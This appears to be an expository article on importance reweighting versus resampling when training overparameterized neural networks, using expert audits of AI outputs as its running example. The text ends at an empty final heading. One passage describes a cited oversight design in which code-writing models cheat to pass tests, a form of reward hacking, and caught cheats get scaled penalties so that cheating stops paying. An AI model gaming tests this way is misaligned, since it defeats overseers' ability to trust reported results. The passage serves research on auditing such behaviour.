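# Reweighting versus resampling when training overparameterized neural networks

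## Two ways to make a training example count more

For each training example, the loss measures a machine-learning model's error as a number. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large language model) to lower the average loss. By default every example counts once, which works poorly when the training set looks different from the cases that matter. For example, the multilingual web corpus used in *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) holds 2,733 billion tokens (word fragments) of English and 1 billion of Swahili, so a model trained with equal weight on every token will mostly learn English.

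Practitioners can change how much a training example counts in two ways. Reweighting multiplies the example's loss by an importance weight, which sets how many cases the example stands for, and still draws examples at their original frequency. Resampling leaves the losses unscaled and changes how often training draws each example. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, present both as uses of the same statistical identity. The two methods may not be interchangeable for large neural networks trained for a long time, although many people treat them that way.

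### An audit with two rates

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs, far more than human experts can judge. Of these, 8,000 are routine and 2,000 are high-risk, such as medical advice. The experts audit 5% of the routine outputs and 50% of the high-risk ones. Each audited output gets an importance weight of 1/p, where p is the audit rate, the probability that the experts audit a given output. Each audited routine output therefore represents 20 outputs, and each audited high-risk output represents 2.

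| | Routine | High-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Audit rate p | 5% | 50% | |
| Audited samples | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Importance weight 1/p | 20 | 2 | |
| Weighted total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of influence without weights | 29% | 71% | |
| Share of influence with weights | 80% | 20% | |

Someone who trained on the 1,400 audits as they stand would give routine outputs 29% of the influence, although they make up 80% of what the model does. (Influence here means share of the total weight. The actual pull of an example on the parameters also depends on how wrong the model is about it.)

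It often makes sense to audit some items at a higher rate than others. Penn State's course page *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the example of estimating job openings in a city by surveying firms. Most firms are small but most openings are at large ones, so it is better to sample large firms more often and correct for this afterwards. In AI training, the audit rate may vary from one output to the next. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an auditor, itself a trained AI system, whose probability of auditing an answer depends on the prompt.

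### Why the weight is 1/p

The weight comes from survey statistics. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson showed that a survey can include people with different probabilities and still estimate a population total without bias, as long as the surveyor knows those probabilities and none is zero (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023, *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*).

The proof takes two lines. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on output i. Let Rᵢ be 1 if an expert audits that output, which happens with probability pᵢ, and 0 if not. Then

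E[(Rᵢ/pᵢ) · ℓᵢ] = pᵢ · (1/pᵢ) · ℓᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) · 0 = ℓᵢ,

and summing over all outputs, E[Σ (Rᵢ/pᵢ) · ℓᵢ] = Σ ℓᵢ.

So, averaged over which outputs the experts happen to pick, the weighted loss on the audited samples equals the loss on all 10,000. This requires every output to have a nonzero chance of being picked. If the experts never look at Finnish outputs, no choice of weights can make the audited samples represent those outputs.

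Weighted estimates equal the true total on average, but an estimate from a single sample can miss it. In a Penn State example, three farms grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in all. A surveyor draws two farms with unequal probabilities and applies the Horvitz–Thompson formula. The possible estimates range from 16.67 to 54.90, and none equals 42, but their probability-weighted average is exactly 42. Similarly, in the audit example, if a separate random draw decides whether to audit each routine output, 400 is only the expected number of audits. The standard deviation of that number is about 19, and since each audit counts for 20, the weighted total typically misses 8,000 by a few hundred. The weighted total for the high-risk outputs has a standard deviation of about 45.

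*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) describes the closest match in machine learning. Unlabelled cases arrive one at a time, and the algorithm sets a probability p for each and requests its label with that probability. A labelled case enters the training set with weight 1/p, and the learner then picks the candidate model with the lowest weighted loss. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the weighted loss of every candidate in a finite set comes close to its true loss, so long as p stays above some fixed minimum. Their bound on the error is proportional to one over that minimum, so a very low minimum weakens the guarantee even when the weights are exactly right.

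### Drawing an example more often instead

The way a training step works explains how resampling achieves the same result. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. Each training step computes the gradient and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over a large training set at every step is too slow, so nearly all training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a few randomly chosen examples at each step. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

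Write gᵢ for the gradient on audited sample i, and take the simplest case, one sample per step. Reweighting draws each of the 1,400 samples with equal probability and multiplies its gradient by 20 or 2. The expected gradient is

(1/1,400) · (20 · Σ gᵢ over routine audits + 2 · Σ gᵢ over high-risk audits).

Resampling leaves the gradients alone and draws each routine audit ten times as often as each high-risk audit. That makes 400 × 10 + 1,000 × 1 = 5,000 shares, and the expected gradient is

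(1/5,000) · (10 · Σ gᵢ over routine audits + 1 · Σ gᵢ over high-risk audits).

Both sums weight a routine audit ten times as heavily as a high-risk one, so they point in the same direction. They differ only by a factor of about 7.14, the average importance weight in the training set. Dividing the weights by that average gives 2.8 for a routine audit and 0.28 for a high-risk one, which makes the two expected gradients identical.

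Other standard definitions give the same two numbers. *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) defines a group's weight as its share of the population divided by its share of the data. For routine outputs, that is 80% divided by 28.6%, or 2.8. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives a formula for data with a selection bias, which divides the overall chance of selection by the chance for the particular case. For a routine output, that is 14% divided by 5%, which is also 2.8.

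The equality holds well beyond this example. Li and colleagues prove that when each step uses the whole training set, doubling an example's loss gives exactly the same total loss as adding a second copy of it to the data. They also prove that when each step uses a random draw, the two methods have the same gradient on average. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) describes them as two optimization algorithms for one objective. Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from the path training takes, for instance from how much the gradient varies between steps.

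### What "resampling" can mean

People use the word for at least three operations, and much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. In the audit example, each operation can restore the four-to-one balance between routine and high-risk outputs.

Replay, which many papers call oversampling or upsampling, trains the model on the same stored examples more often. The training set still contains 400 distinct routine audits, so replay adds no new information from the experts about routine outputs.

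Undersampling removes distinct examples of the over-represented group. Here it would keep all 400 routine audits and a random 100 of the 1,000 high-risk ones, discarding 900 expert verdicts. On average, the remaining data matches what the experts would have gathered by auditing everything at 5%. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) compares oversampling and undersampling as common remedies for rare image classes. An and colleagues call both resampling, which is fine for their mathematics because the average loss is the same, but it hides the fact that undersampling, unlike replay, loses information.

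Of these operations, only collecting new examples adds information. If the experts raised the routine audit rate to 50%, they would have about 4,000 routine audits alongside the 1,000 high-risk ones, but they would have to make 3,600 more judgements. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) studies how many data points to gather from each group, which it calls dataset allocation.

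*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) compares repeated examples with fresh ones in linear regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. Going through N examples K times does about as well as one pass through K × N fresh examples, as long as K is much smaller than the logarithm of N. Beyond that the benefit levels off, and however long training continues, repetition does only as well as one pass through some multiple of N log N fresh examples. The natural logarithm of 400 is about 6, so if the result carried over to networks, which is not a safe assumption, showing each routine audit ten times would already be too many for a copy to be nearly as good as a new verdict.

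*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that developers of early large language models mostly trained for a single epoch, and that researchers at the time warned that repeated text led to memorization. The question has since shifted from whether to reuse data to how, and the developers of Phi-4 reported gains from training for up to 12 epochs on synthetic text. A small set of expensive expert verdicts is a natural candidate for reuse. Reuse is more complicated in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards on its own outputs, because a stored verdict is off-policy. This means that an earlier version of the model produced the output being judged, and the current version might no longer write anything similar.

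### When the audit rate is the same everywhere

Now suppose that the experts audit all 10,000 outputs at the same 5% rate and that training uses only the audited ones. Every sample then has a weight of 20, which factors out of the sum. An SGD step is the gradient times a step size, so a weight of 20 with a step size of 0.001 has the same effect as a weight of 1 with a step size of 0.02. (The two are not quite equivalent if the training objective also contains a fixed penalty on large parameters, because the 20 multiplies the loss but not the penalty.) The choice between weights and replay can't change which outputs the model learns most from, because there is no imbalance to correct.

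The choice matters when audit rates differ, as in the table, and also at a single rate if training mixes audited and unaudited signals. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mix. A model writes small programs, and any program that passes a test gets a reward of 1.2. Some programs pass by cheating, which only an audit reveals, and the budget covers audits of 28% of the passing programs. The designers want a cheat to earn −0.8 on average. If they gave −0.8 to each cheat they caught, the other 72% would keep their 1.2, and cheating would earn 0.28 × (−0.8) + 0.72 × 1.2 = 0.64 on average, more than the 0.2 for a well-formed honest failure. One of the designs the paper compares therefore scales the correction by 1/p and gives a caught cheat 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.94, which brings the average to −0.8. The factor 1/p is a constant here too, but it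 multiplies only the audited part of the signal, so changing the step size could not have the same effect.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the same construction for scoring AI agents when there is money for some human labels. The method starts with a predicted score for every case. Where a human has checked the case, it takes the human's label minus the prediction, divides that difference by p, and adds the result to the predicted score. The average of these scores is unbiased even if the predictions are bad.

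### Networks that can fit everything

Everything so far applies to any kind of model, but the model's size also matters. Byrd and Lipton begin with a model that is too simple for its data, a straight line fitted to points from a curve. The line can't fit every point, and importance weights influence where the errors fall. A modern neural network is usually overparameterized, meaning it has enough parameters to fit every training example. Training data are separable if the model can classify all of them without error, and interpolation means fitting every training target exactly. Once a network classifies all 1,400 audits correctly, there are no errors left to trade off between routine and high-risk outputs, and multiplying a near-zero loss by twenty still leaves it near zero.

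Many settings of the parameters will fit the same 1,400 audits, and they can disagree about outputs that no expert has seen. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to settle on a particular one of these solutions. For classifiers, the important case involves the margin, which is how far an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, as scored by the model. The max-margin solution is the classifier whose smallest margin is as large as possible for a given parameter size. If outputs lie on a line, with the highest acceptable one at 2 and the lowest harmful one at 6, the max-margin boundary is at 4. Giving the example at 2 a weight of 20, or including it twenty times, doesn't move the boundary.

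Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades with more epochs. An and colleagues argue that resampling is better because SGD works more reliably with it than with large weights. Other remedies try to make the effect of the weights last. Penalizing large parameters restored part of it in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, and Kimura and Hino list a proposal called importance tempering, which changes the loss function. Researchers often judge such remedies by worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any subgroup, because a good overall average can hide a failure on the high-risk fifth of the outputs.

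The picture of the line suggests that the effect of replay may fade too. If long training ends at the max-margin solution, only the positions of the examples determine the boundary, and a copy has the same position as the original. Byrd and Lipton draw this consequence from the theory of linear networks, for both oversampling and reweighting. Deleting the example at 2, however, would move the boundary.

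## Experiments in which importance weights lose their effect

Importance weights do not affect where the boundary falls between points on a line, but this simple case is a poor guide to neural networks with many layers. The theory that Byrd and Lipton started from covered only linear networks, which can draw only straight boundaries, however many layers they have. Their experiments tested whether the nonlinear networks used in practice behave the same way.

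### From points on a plane to cats and dogs

The first experiment used data small enough to plot. One class was 512 random points in two dimensions, and the other was a rotated and shifted copy, placed so that a straight line could separate the two. Logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, and a small neural network with 64 hidden units each trained on these points for 10,000 epochs. Early in training, the boundary depended on which class had the larger weight. With more epochs, the boundaries for different weights converged near the max-margin line.

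In the main experiment, Byrd and Lipton used the 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network (the usual design for images) to tell the two apart for 1,000 epochs. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and ran each with nine random sets of starting parameters. Then they counted how many test images each network classified as dogs.

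If the weights work, a network whose loss counts each dog 256 times as heavily as each cat should classify far more images as dogs. Byrd and Lipton saw this effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they found no clear correlation between the weights and the share of images classified as dogs. The networks classified between 80% and 85% of test images correctly, so they still made many errors that the weights could have shifted from one class to the other.

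The networks also classified images from the other eight classes, such as trucks and frogs, and 1,000 images of random noise. The training data provide little information about how to classify such images, so two networks that classify cat and dog images identically could still differ here. But the weights had no clear lasting effect on these classifications either, and nearly all the networks labeled nearly all the noise images as cats.

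The shares of dogs began to converge only long after the networks had reached perfect accuracy on the training set. Importance weights can therefore still affect a network that has just learned to classify every training example correctly.

The effect of the weights lasted longest, relative to normal training time, in a language task. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller dataset, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4 epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Someone who trained for the usual time would stop while the weights still had an effect. Byrd and Lipton point to a similar gap for images. An earlier paper by Lipton and others had used weights on CIFAR-10 networks trained for 10 epochs,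 whereas some networks needed up to 200 for their test accuracy to converge.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) looked more closely at the early stage of training in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but separated the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The weights changed the order in which the network learned the digits, which is a benefit if training stops at step 100.

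### Do the networks agree image by image?

Byrd and Lipton compared the labels that differently weighted models gave to each test image, because two networks can classify the same share of images as dogs but differ on which ones. On average, 82% of the models agreed on an image's label.

That number needs a baseline, because two networks trained with the same importance weights also disagree if they start from different random parameters. Agreement among random seeds at a fixed weighting was 78%. For images from the other eight classes, agreement was 74% across weightings and 71% across seeds. Changing the weights from one extreme to the other thus appears to alter the predicted labels no more than retraining with a different random seed.

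The comparison is biased, though, because Byrd and Lipton got the 82% by comparing majority votes over nine seeds for each weighting, but got the 78% by comparing single runs. Voting averages out much of the variation between seeds, so votes will tend to agree more often than single runs do, even if the weights have some effect. If single runs were compared in both cases, the figure for different weightings would probably fall below 82%, perhaps below 78%. The results make a large lasting effect of the weights implausible, but they don't establish that the weights matter less than the seed.

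### What brought the effect back

Byrd and Lipton then tested two kinds of regularization. L2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared parameters, restored part of the effect of importance weights. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, restored none of it, even though people often use the two interchangeably to prevent overfitting. To explain the difference, they argue that a network that already classifies everything correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its parameters larger, which the L2 penalty stops but dropout doesn't.

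Importance weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs in a residual network (a deeper design with shortcuts between layers), but the effect vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalization, which rescales the signals passing between layers to a standard range. They don't have a good explanation for this. Batch normalization limits the influence of parameter size in every layer but the last, yet the last layer's parameters still grew large.

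Byrd and Lipton got the same result when they switched from plain SGD to Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, and when they replaced cats and dogs with cars and trucks. When they undersampled one class, weights also failed to correct the resulting imbalance.

When every image clearly shows a cat or a dog, the ideal classifier is the same at every weighting, so the weights may have had little effect for that reason. To test this explanation, Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. An image that looks like a cat then has a 95% chance of the label "cat" and a 5% chance of the label "dog", so if mistakes on dogs are weighted more than 19 times as heavily as mistakes on cats, the best classifier labels every image "dog". The network did not do this even at 256:1. The weights again made little difference, because the network could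 still fit all 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones.

This result is the most worrying one for audits because experts disagree and make mistakes, and a large network can memorize their mistaken verdicts along with the correct ones.

Byrd and Lipton were unhappy with L2 regularization as a remedy. If the effect of an importance weight depends on the L2 penalty, then a weight of 20 has different effects at different penalties, and the sampling design doesn't determine which penalty would make it act as a weight of 20. They call this "(seemingly) the wrong abstraction". Early stopping has the same drawback, because the effect of a weight then depends on the number of epochs.

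### A repetition in 2025

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with the same network design. The study used seven weightings between 128:1 and 1:128, with three seeds and 500 epochs. By about epoch 230, the results for all the weightings had converged, and the networks classified half of the test images as dogs, the correct share. As before, L2 regularization restored part of the weighting effect and dropout did not.

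The results differed when the training set was imbalanced, with up to 16 times as many images of one animal as of the other. Weights did not correct the imbalance, and adding L2 regularization did not help. Vo suspects that the changing size of the training set may be the cause, but did not test this. If the result holds up, L2 regularization, the best-known remedy, fails on imbalanced data, where people most often want weights.

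In another of Vo's experiments, however, weights still helped a small neural network after 10,000 epochs. The data were two interlocking crescents of points with a 10:1 class imbalance, and the network was flexible enough to separate the classes. Slow training may explain the result, since Vo's step-size rule for the two-dimensional data gave steps a hundred times smaller than Byrd and Lipton's.

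A last experiment tested whether the finding extends from imbalanced labels to imbalanced inputs. The network had to tell animals from vehicles when the mix of cats and dogs (or cars and trucks) differed between training and testing. Test accuracy was about 50.3% with or without weights, roughly what guessing would give. Vo attributes this to the variety within each class, but animals and vehicles should be easier to tell apart than cats and dogs, so a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely. Either way, the experiment can't show whether weights matter for imbalanced inputs. Overall, the replication confirms the central result on the same photographs and the same kind of network, but adds little beyond that.

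### Weights that correct for selective labelling

Class weights are quite different from the weights in the audit problem, which depend on the chance that an expert checked an example. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) tested weights like those used in audits in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. In active learning, a model helps choose which examples people label, favouring those it expects to learn most from. The labelled set then over-represents unusual and difficult cases, as it would in an audit that targets risky outputs.

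Their correction is a refinement of 1/p for labels bought one at a time from a fixed pool. Suppose the pool holds N examples, M of which will get labels, and the procedure picks the m-th example with probability q. Its weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1).

The product (N − m + 1) · q is the example's chance of being picked divided by the average chance among the examples still in the pool. With a pool of 10,000 outputs and a budget of 1,400 labels, the first output picked gets a weight of 0.57 if it was twice as likely as average to be chosen, and 1.86 if it was half as likely. Plain inverse probability would give 0.5 and 2. The formula's weights are closer to 1 because no example is labelled twice, so a larger budget leaves less of the pool unlabelled and less to correct. If the budget covers the whole pool, every weight is 1.

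The correction worked as intended for linear regression. An unweighted line fitted to the selected points tilted towards the unusual ones, while the weighted line nearly matched the line fitted to the whole pool.

Correcting with importance weights didn't help neural networks. Farquhar and colleagues trained a Bayesian network (one that keeps a range of plausible values for each parameter) with about 80,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. They made the dataset deliberately difficult, with 10% random labels and 100 times as many zeros as nines. They started with 10 labels and added one at a time. After every third label, they trained separate networks with and without the correction on the same data. The corrected networks did slightly but measurably worse on the test set. In variations on the experiment, including ones with pictures of clothing and a balanced set of digits, results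 were similar or slightly worse with the correction.

Farquhar and colleagues used the weights to estimate the loss of a network that was already trained. The estimates were unbiased, and on the digits they varied no more from sample to sample than the unweighted estimates, so the weights themselves were not the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues explain this by two errors that offset each other. Choosing difficult examples makes the average training loss higher than the loss on typical cases. Overfitting makes it too low, because a flexible model fits the examples it trained on better than new ones. On the digits the two errors were about the same size, so removing the selection error left nothing to offset the overfitting. On the clothing pictures overfitting was much the larger error, so removing the selection error made little difference. A straight line fitted to many points hardly overfits,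 so in linear regression the selection error was the one that mattered. They add that each training point affects the whole line, whereas in a deep network it mostly affects predictions for similar inputs.

*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) directly tests the explanation that overfitting and selection errors cancel. It uses networks that adapt their depth to the amount of data and so overfit much less. On some datasets the selection error was clearly larger than the overfitting error, so importance weights should have helped, but they had almost no effect. Murray and colleagues propose that the weights remove bias but make the trained model vary more from one training sample to the next, and that these two changes roughly offset each other. They also dispute that overfitting and selection errors can cancel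 at all, because variance can only add to the total in the standard breakdown of error.

Their experiment is good evidence that cancellation is not the full explanation, but they did not test their own hypothesis. Fading could also have contributed to the original result. Farquhar and colleagues stopped training once validation results no longer improved, but each epoch ran through 1,000 copies of the labelled images, so the network saw each label thousands of times.

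Their advice to use weights when evaluating a finished model still holds despite the dispute, because evaluation involves no training and therefore no overfitting. An auditor who wants to know how often a model goes wrong should therefore weight the verdicts by 1/p, even if the same weights turn out to have little effect in training.

### Larger pretrained models

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) interpret the earlier experiments as showing that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. They study a case where weights should still have an effect: retraining only a network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit all the data.

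LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested class weights on larger, pretrained models. They fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments and ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image model, to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs. They trained until the loss was close to zero, which took about three times as many steps as usual on the photographs. The rarer class's weight equaled the imbalance ratio, which was 7.85 for toxic comments and 5.71 for blond hair.

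On both datasets, worst-group accuracy fell sharply as training went on, and the weighted models were eventually no better than models trained without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Few of the blond people in the photographs are men, and putting a heavy weight on each of those images leads the model to memorize them. Stopping training at a well-chosen time appeared to prevent the drop in accuracy.

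Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found similar collapses when they weighted smaller groups, such as blond men, instead of whole classes. In their measurements, a retrained last layer approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly, which makes it doubtful that the max-margin limit explains a collapse within an ordinary training run. Memorizing a few heavily weighted examples would take much less time.

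### Beyond classifiers trained to the end

Even BERT, with about 110 million parameters, is hundreds of times smaller than many current language models, and it was used as a classifier. Weights easily lose their effect in classification because each example has one right label and a large network can learn them all. But in text generation tasks such as translation, a sentence has many acceptable outputs, so a model trained on a large collection of translations keeps making errors, and weights can reduce some of these at the expense of others.

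The translation experiments by Li and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained one model on tens of millions of sentence pairs for French or Czech and 600,000 for Romanian, and gave the Romanian examples larger weights. With enough training, the weighted model reached the same validation loss on Romanian as a model trained by resampling, and the weights continued to balance the languages until training ended.

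A set of 1,400 audits is much closer to the cat-and-dog case, since a large model could memorize all the verdicts. But the importance weights would lose their effect only after enough training. Judging by the BERT results, they would still have a clear effect after 3 or 4 epochs of fine-tuning.

Audit weights also vary among examples with the same label, unlike most of the weights in these experiments. Byrd and Lipton gave every dog the same weight, which can only favour one answer over the other. In an audit, two harmful outputs may carry weights of 20 and 2, depending on how likely the experts were to check them, so the weights also affect which kinds of harmful output the model learns to recognize. Only Farquhar and colleagues and Murray and colleagues tested weights that varied in this way, and both used small networks with few labels.

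## Why the weights fade: what the proofs show

Experiments on a handful of networks don't reveal why importance weights fade, or whether they would fade in an untested network. Researchers have proved that they must fade in some simpler models, mostly linear classifiers and networks with extremely wide layers. The reason and the speed depend on the loss. The weights' effect fades slowly under the losses that most classifiers use, for a reason that one line of algebra explains, but quickly and for a different reason under squared loss, which is common for predicting numbers.

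### A fixed head start

The exponential loss of an example with margin m is exp(−m). It is large for an example on the wrong side of the boundary, where m is negative, and approaches zero as m grows. Multiplying it by an importance weight w gives

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w)).

An example with weight w therefore has the same loss as an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by ln w. Training has to push the weighted example further from the boundary to make its loss equally low, which gives it an extra margin of about ln w. This extra margin is modest even for large weights, because the logarithm grows slowly. A weight of 2 adds 0.7, a weight of 20 adds 3.0, and Byrd and Lipton's most extreme weight, 256, adds 5.5. In the audit example, the weights give routine audits an extra margin of 2.3 over high-risk ones.

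A head start of 2.3 matters less when the margins are larger. The standard loss for two-class problems is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−m)), which is almost the same as exp(−m) when m is large. Under this loss, the margin is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives the correct label a 99% chance, the margin is 4.6 and the head start is about half of it. At 99.99%, the margin is 9.2 and the head start is about a quarter of it.

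On separable data, margins can grow without limit. If a linear classifier makes no errors, doubling all its parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so training keeps making the parameters larger. The head start stays at 2.3, so it shrinks relative to the margins.

Two points on a line are enough to see this happen. Put an acceptable output at −1 with weight 1, and a harmful output at +1 with weight 10. The model gives an output at position x the score ax + b, where a is the slope and b the intercept, and labels it harmful if the score is positive. The harmful output then has margin a + b and the acceptable one has margin a − b, so the weighted exponential loss is

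10 · exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b)) = exp(−a) · (10 · exp(−b) + exp(b)).

For any slope a, the bracket is smallest when exp(2b) = 10, so the intercept b is ln(10)/2, or about 1.15. The boundary lies where the score is zero, at x = −1.15/a. With a slope of 3, it is at −0.38, well towards the acceptable output, so the model labels more of the line harmful. With a slope of 15, it is at −0.08, close to the midpoint. The boundary moves because the slope grows while the intercept stays the same.

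This example can be solved exactly if training starts from a = b = 0 and takes very small steps, each using both points. Let t be the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The harmful output's margin is then ln(1 + 20t) and the acceptable output's is ln(1 + 2t). The harmful output's weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as training on it for ten times as long. Because margins grow with the logarithm of training time, this adds only 2.3 to its margin. With a step size of 0.01, the slope reaches 3 after about 300 steps and 15 after about 50 million.

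### The max-margin limit

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result for linear classifiers without weights. They studied gradient descent, the version of SGD that uses the whole training set at every step. The data must be separable, the loss must shrink exponentially for large margins (as the logistic loss does), and the step size must be small enough. The starting point can be anything. After t steps, the parameters are

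θ(t) = θ̂ · ln t + r(t),

where θ̂ is the shortest list of parameters, measured by the sum of squares, that gives every example a margin of at least 1. It points in the max-margin direction. For almost all datasets, the remainder r(t) stays bounded, so as ln t grows, the direction of the parameters approaches that of θ̂. Only the direction matters for labels, because multiplying all the parameters of a linear classifier by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was.

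The proof depends on how the gradient changes as margins grow. Under exponential loss, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−m), so an example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, contribute noticeably. The parameters come to point along a combination of support vectors, which is the condition that defines the max-margin solution.

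Soudry and colleagues also give a formula for the remainder, which holds when the support vectors span the data. For each support vector x, the remainder settles at a value where

(step size) · exp(−r · x) = α,

and α is a number that measures how much that example holds the boundary in place. Adding an importance weight w to the example's loss would put a factor of w on the left-hand side, and r · x would have to rise by ln w to compensate. The weight changes the bounded remainder and leaves the growing term alone. In the two-point example, the remainder contains the intercept of 1.15.

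(The intercept needs some care. If training treats it as one more parameter, as in the two-point example, its square counts towards the size of the parameters, and the limit can differ slightly from the textbook max-margin boundary. For two points at −1 and +1, the two boundaries coincide.)

The max-margin limit is desirable for many purposes. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), standard theory guarantees good accuracy on new data for classifiers with large margins, which helps explain why networks that could overfit often don't. But the guarantee applies to new data that resemble the training set. An audited training set with 29% routine outputs doesn't resemble a stream that is 80% routine, and the max-margin boundary depends only on where the audited outputs lie, not on how many outputs each one represents.

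### How slow is one over log t?

The distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, and Soudry and colleagues gave an example showing that this rate can't be improved in general. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, so the distance at step 1,000 is halved by step one million and halved again by step one trillion. The loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t, so it drops a thousandfold during the first halving and a millionfold during the second. The boundary can therefore still be moving when the loss curve looks flat at zero.

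Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on the 1,400 audits in batches of 32. An epoch takes about 44 steps, so three epochs take about 131. If the linear rate carried over to this case, halving whatever effect the weights had after three epochs would take 131 squared, or roughly 17,000, steps. That is nearly 400 epochs, which is longer than most people would fine-tune.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the same limit holds for deep linear networks trained with exponential loss. Byrd and Lipton had this theory in mind when they ran their experiments, although it did not yet include importance weights.

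### Adding the weights to the theorem

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, put them in. Their Proposition 1 covers linear classifiers on separable data, with a constant step size and any weights between 1/M and M for some fixed number M. It bounds the distance between the direction of the parameters and the max-margin direction, up to a constant factor, by

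(ln n + KL(p\*, w) + M) / (γ\* · ln t),

where n is the number of examples and γ\* is the largest possible margin. As t grows, the bound goes to zero whatever the weights are. A classifier trained with weights of 20 and 2 has the same limit as one trained with no weights, and the rate is still 1/ln t. The weights appear only in the numerator, which affects how far away the classifier is at a given time.

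The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ) compares each example's share of the total weight with its share p\* in determining the max-margin boundary. That share is zero for everything except support vectors. In the two-point example, both points have equal shares, so equal weights give a KL term of zero, while weights of 10:1 give 0.55. By this measure, the best weights for reaching the limit quickly are large for examples near the boundary and small for the rest. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on simulated data, such weights brought a linear classifier to the max-margin solution faster.

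Audit weights have a different purpose, which is to correct the sampling. They depend on how likely the experts were to check an output, which may be unrelated to how close the output lies to the boundary. The weights may therefore speed up or slow down the approach to the max-margin solution, and a slow approach is preferable for correcting the sampling.

The formula's rate is less well supported than its limit. In their appendix, Xu and colleagues derive the KL term in a bound on the squared distance, which by itself would give only the slower rate of 1/√(ln t). The 1/ln t rate comes from a separate argument, similar to the one by Soudry and colleagues, that combines all the constants and so doesn't show how they depend on the weights. The two-point example agrees with the faster rate, since its boundary is at −1.15/a and a grows like ln t.

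### When the data are not separable

Some training sets contain examples that a model can't classify correctly at the same time. Suppose a model sees only the text of each output, and the same sentence appears in a routine conversation, where an expert judges it acceptable, and in a high-risk one, where an expert judges it harmful. The routine verdict has a weight of 20 and the high-risk verdict a weight of 2. No setting of the parameters gives both verdicts a positive margin, because the model must give the same score to the same text. The weighted logistic loss is lowest when the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 20/22, or 91%. Without weights, that probability would be 50%, and more training doesn't remove the difference.

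Proposition 2 by Xu and colleagues gives the general result for linear classifiers. They split the training set into the largest part that the classifier can separate and a non-separable remainder. In the directions that the non-separable examples span, the parameters converge to a single finite solution that minimizes the weighted loss on those examples, so different weights give different solutions. In the other directions, the parameters grow without limit towards a max-margin solution that is the same for all weights. The finite part converges much faster, at a rate of about (ln t)²/t.

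Byrd and Lipton's experiment with flipped labels suggests that wrong labels may do little to preserve the effect of weights in a large network. Their network memorized even the wrong labels, so the training set was separable. No two images are quite identical, and a large network can use any difference between them to fit different labels. For a language model that judges whole conversations, identical inputs with different labels would be rare unless several experts judged the same output. They are very common in text generation, which is consistent with the lasting effect of weights in Li and colleagues' translation experiments.

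### Squared loss has only one endpoint

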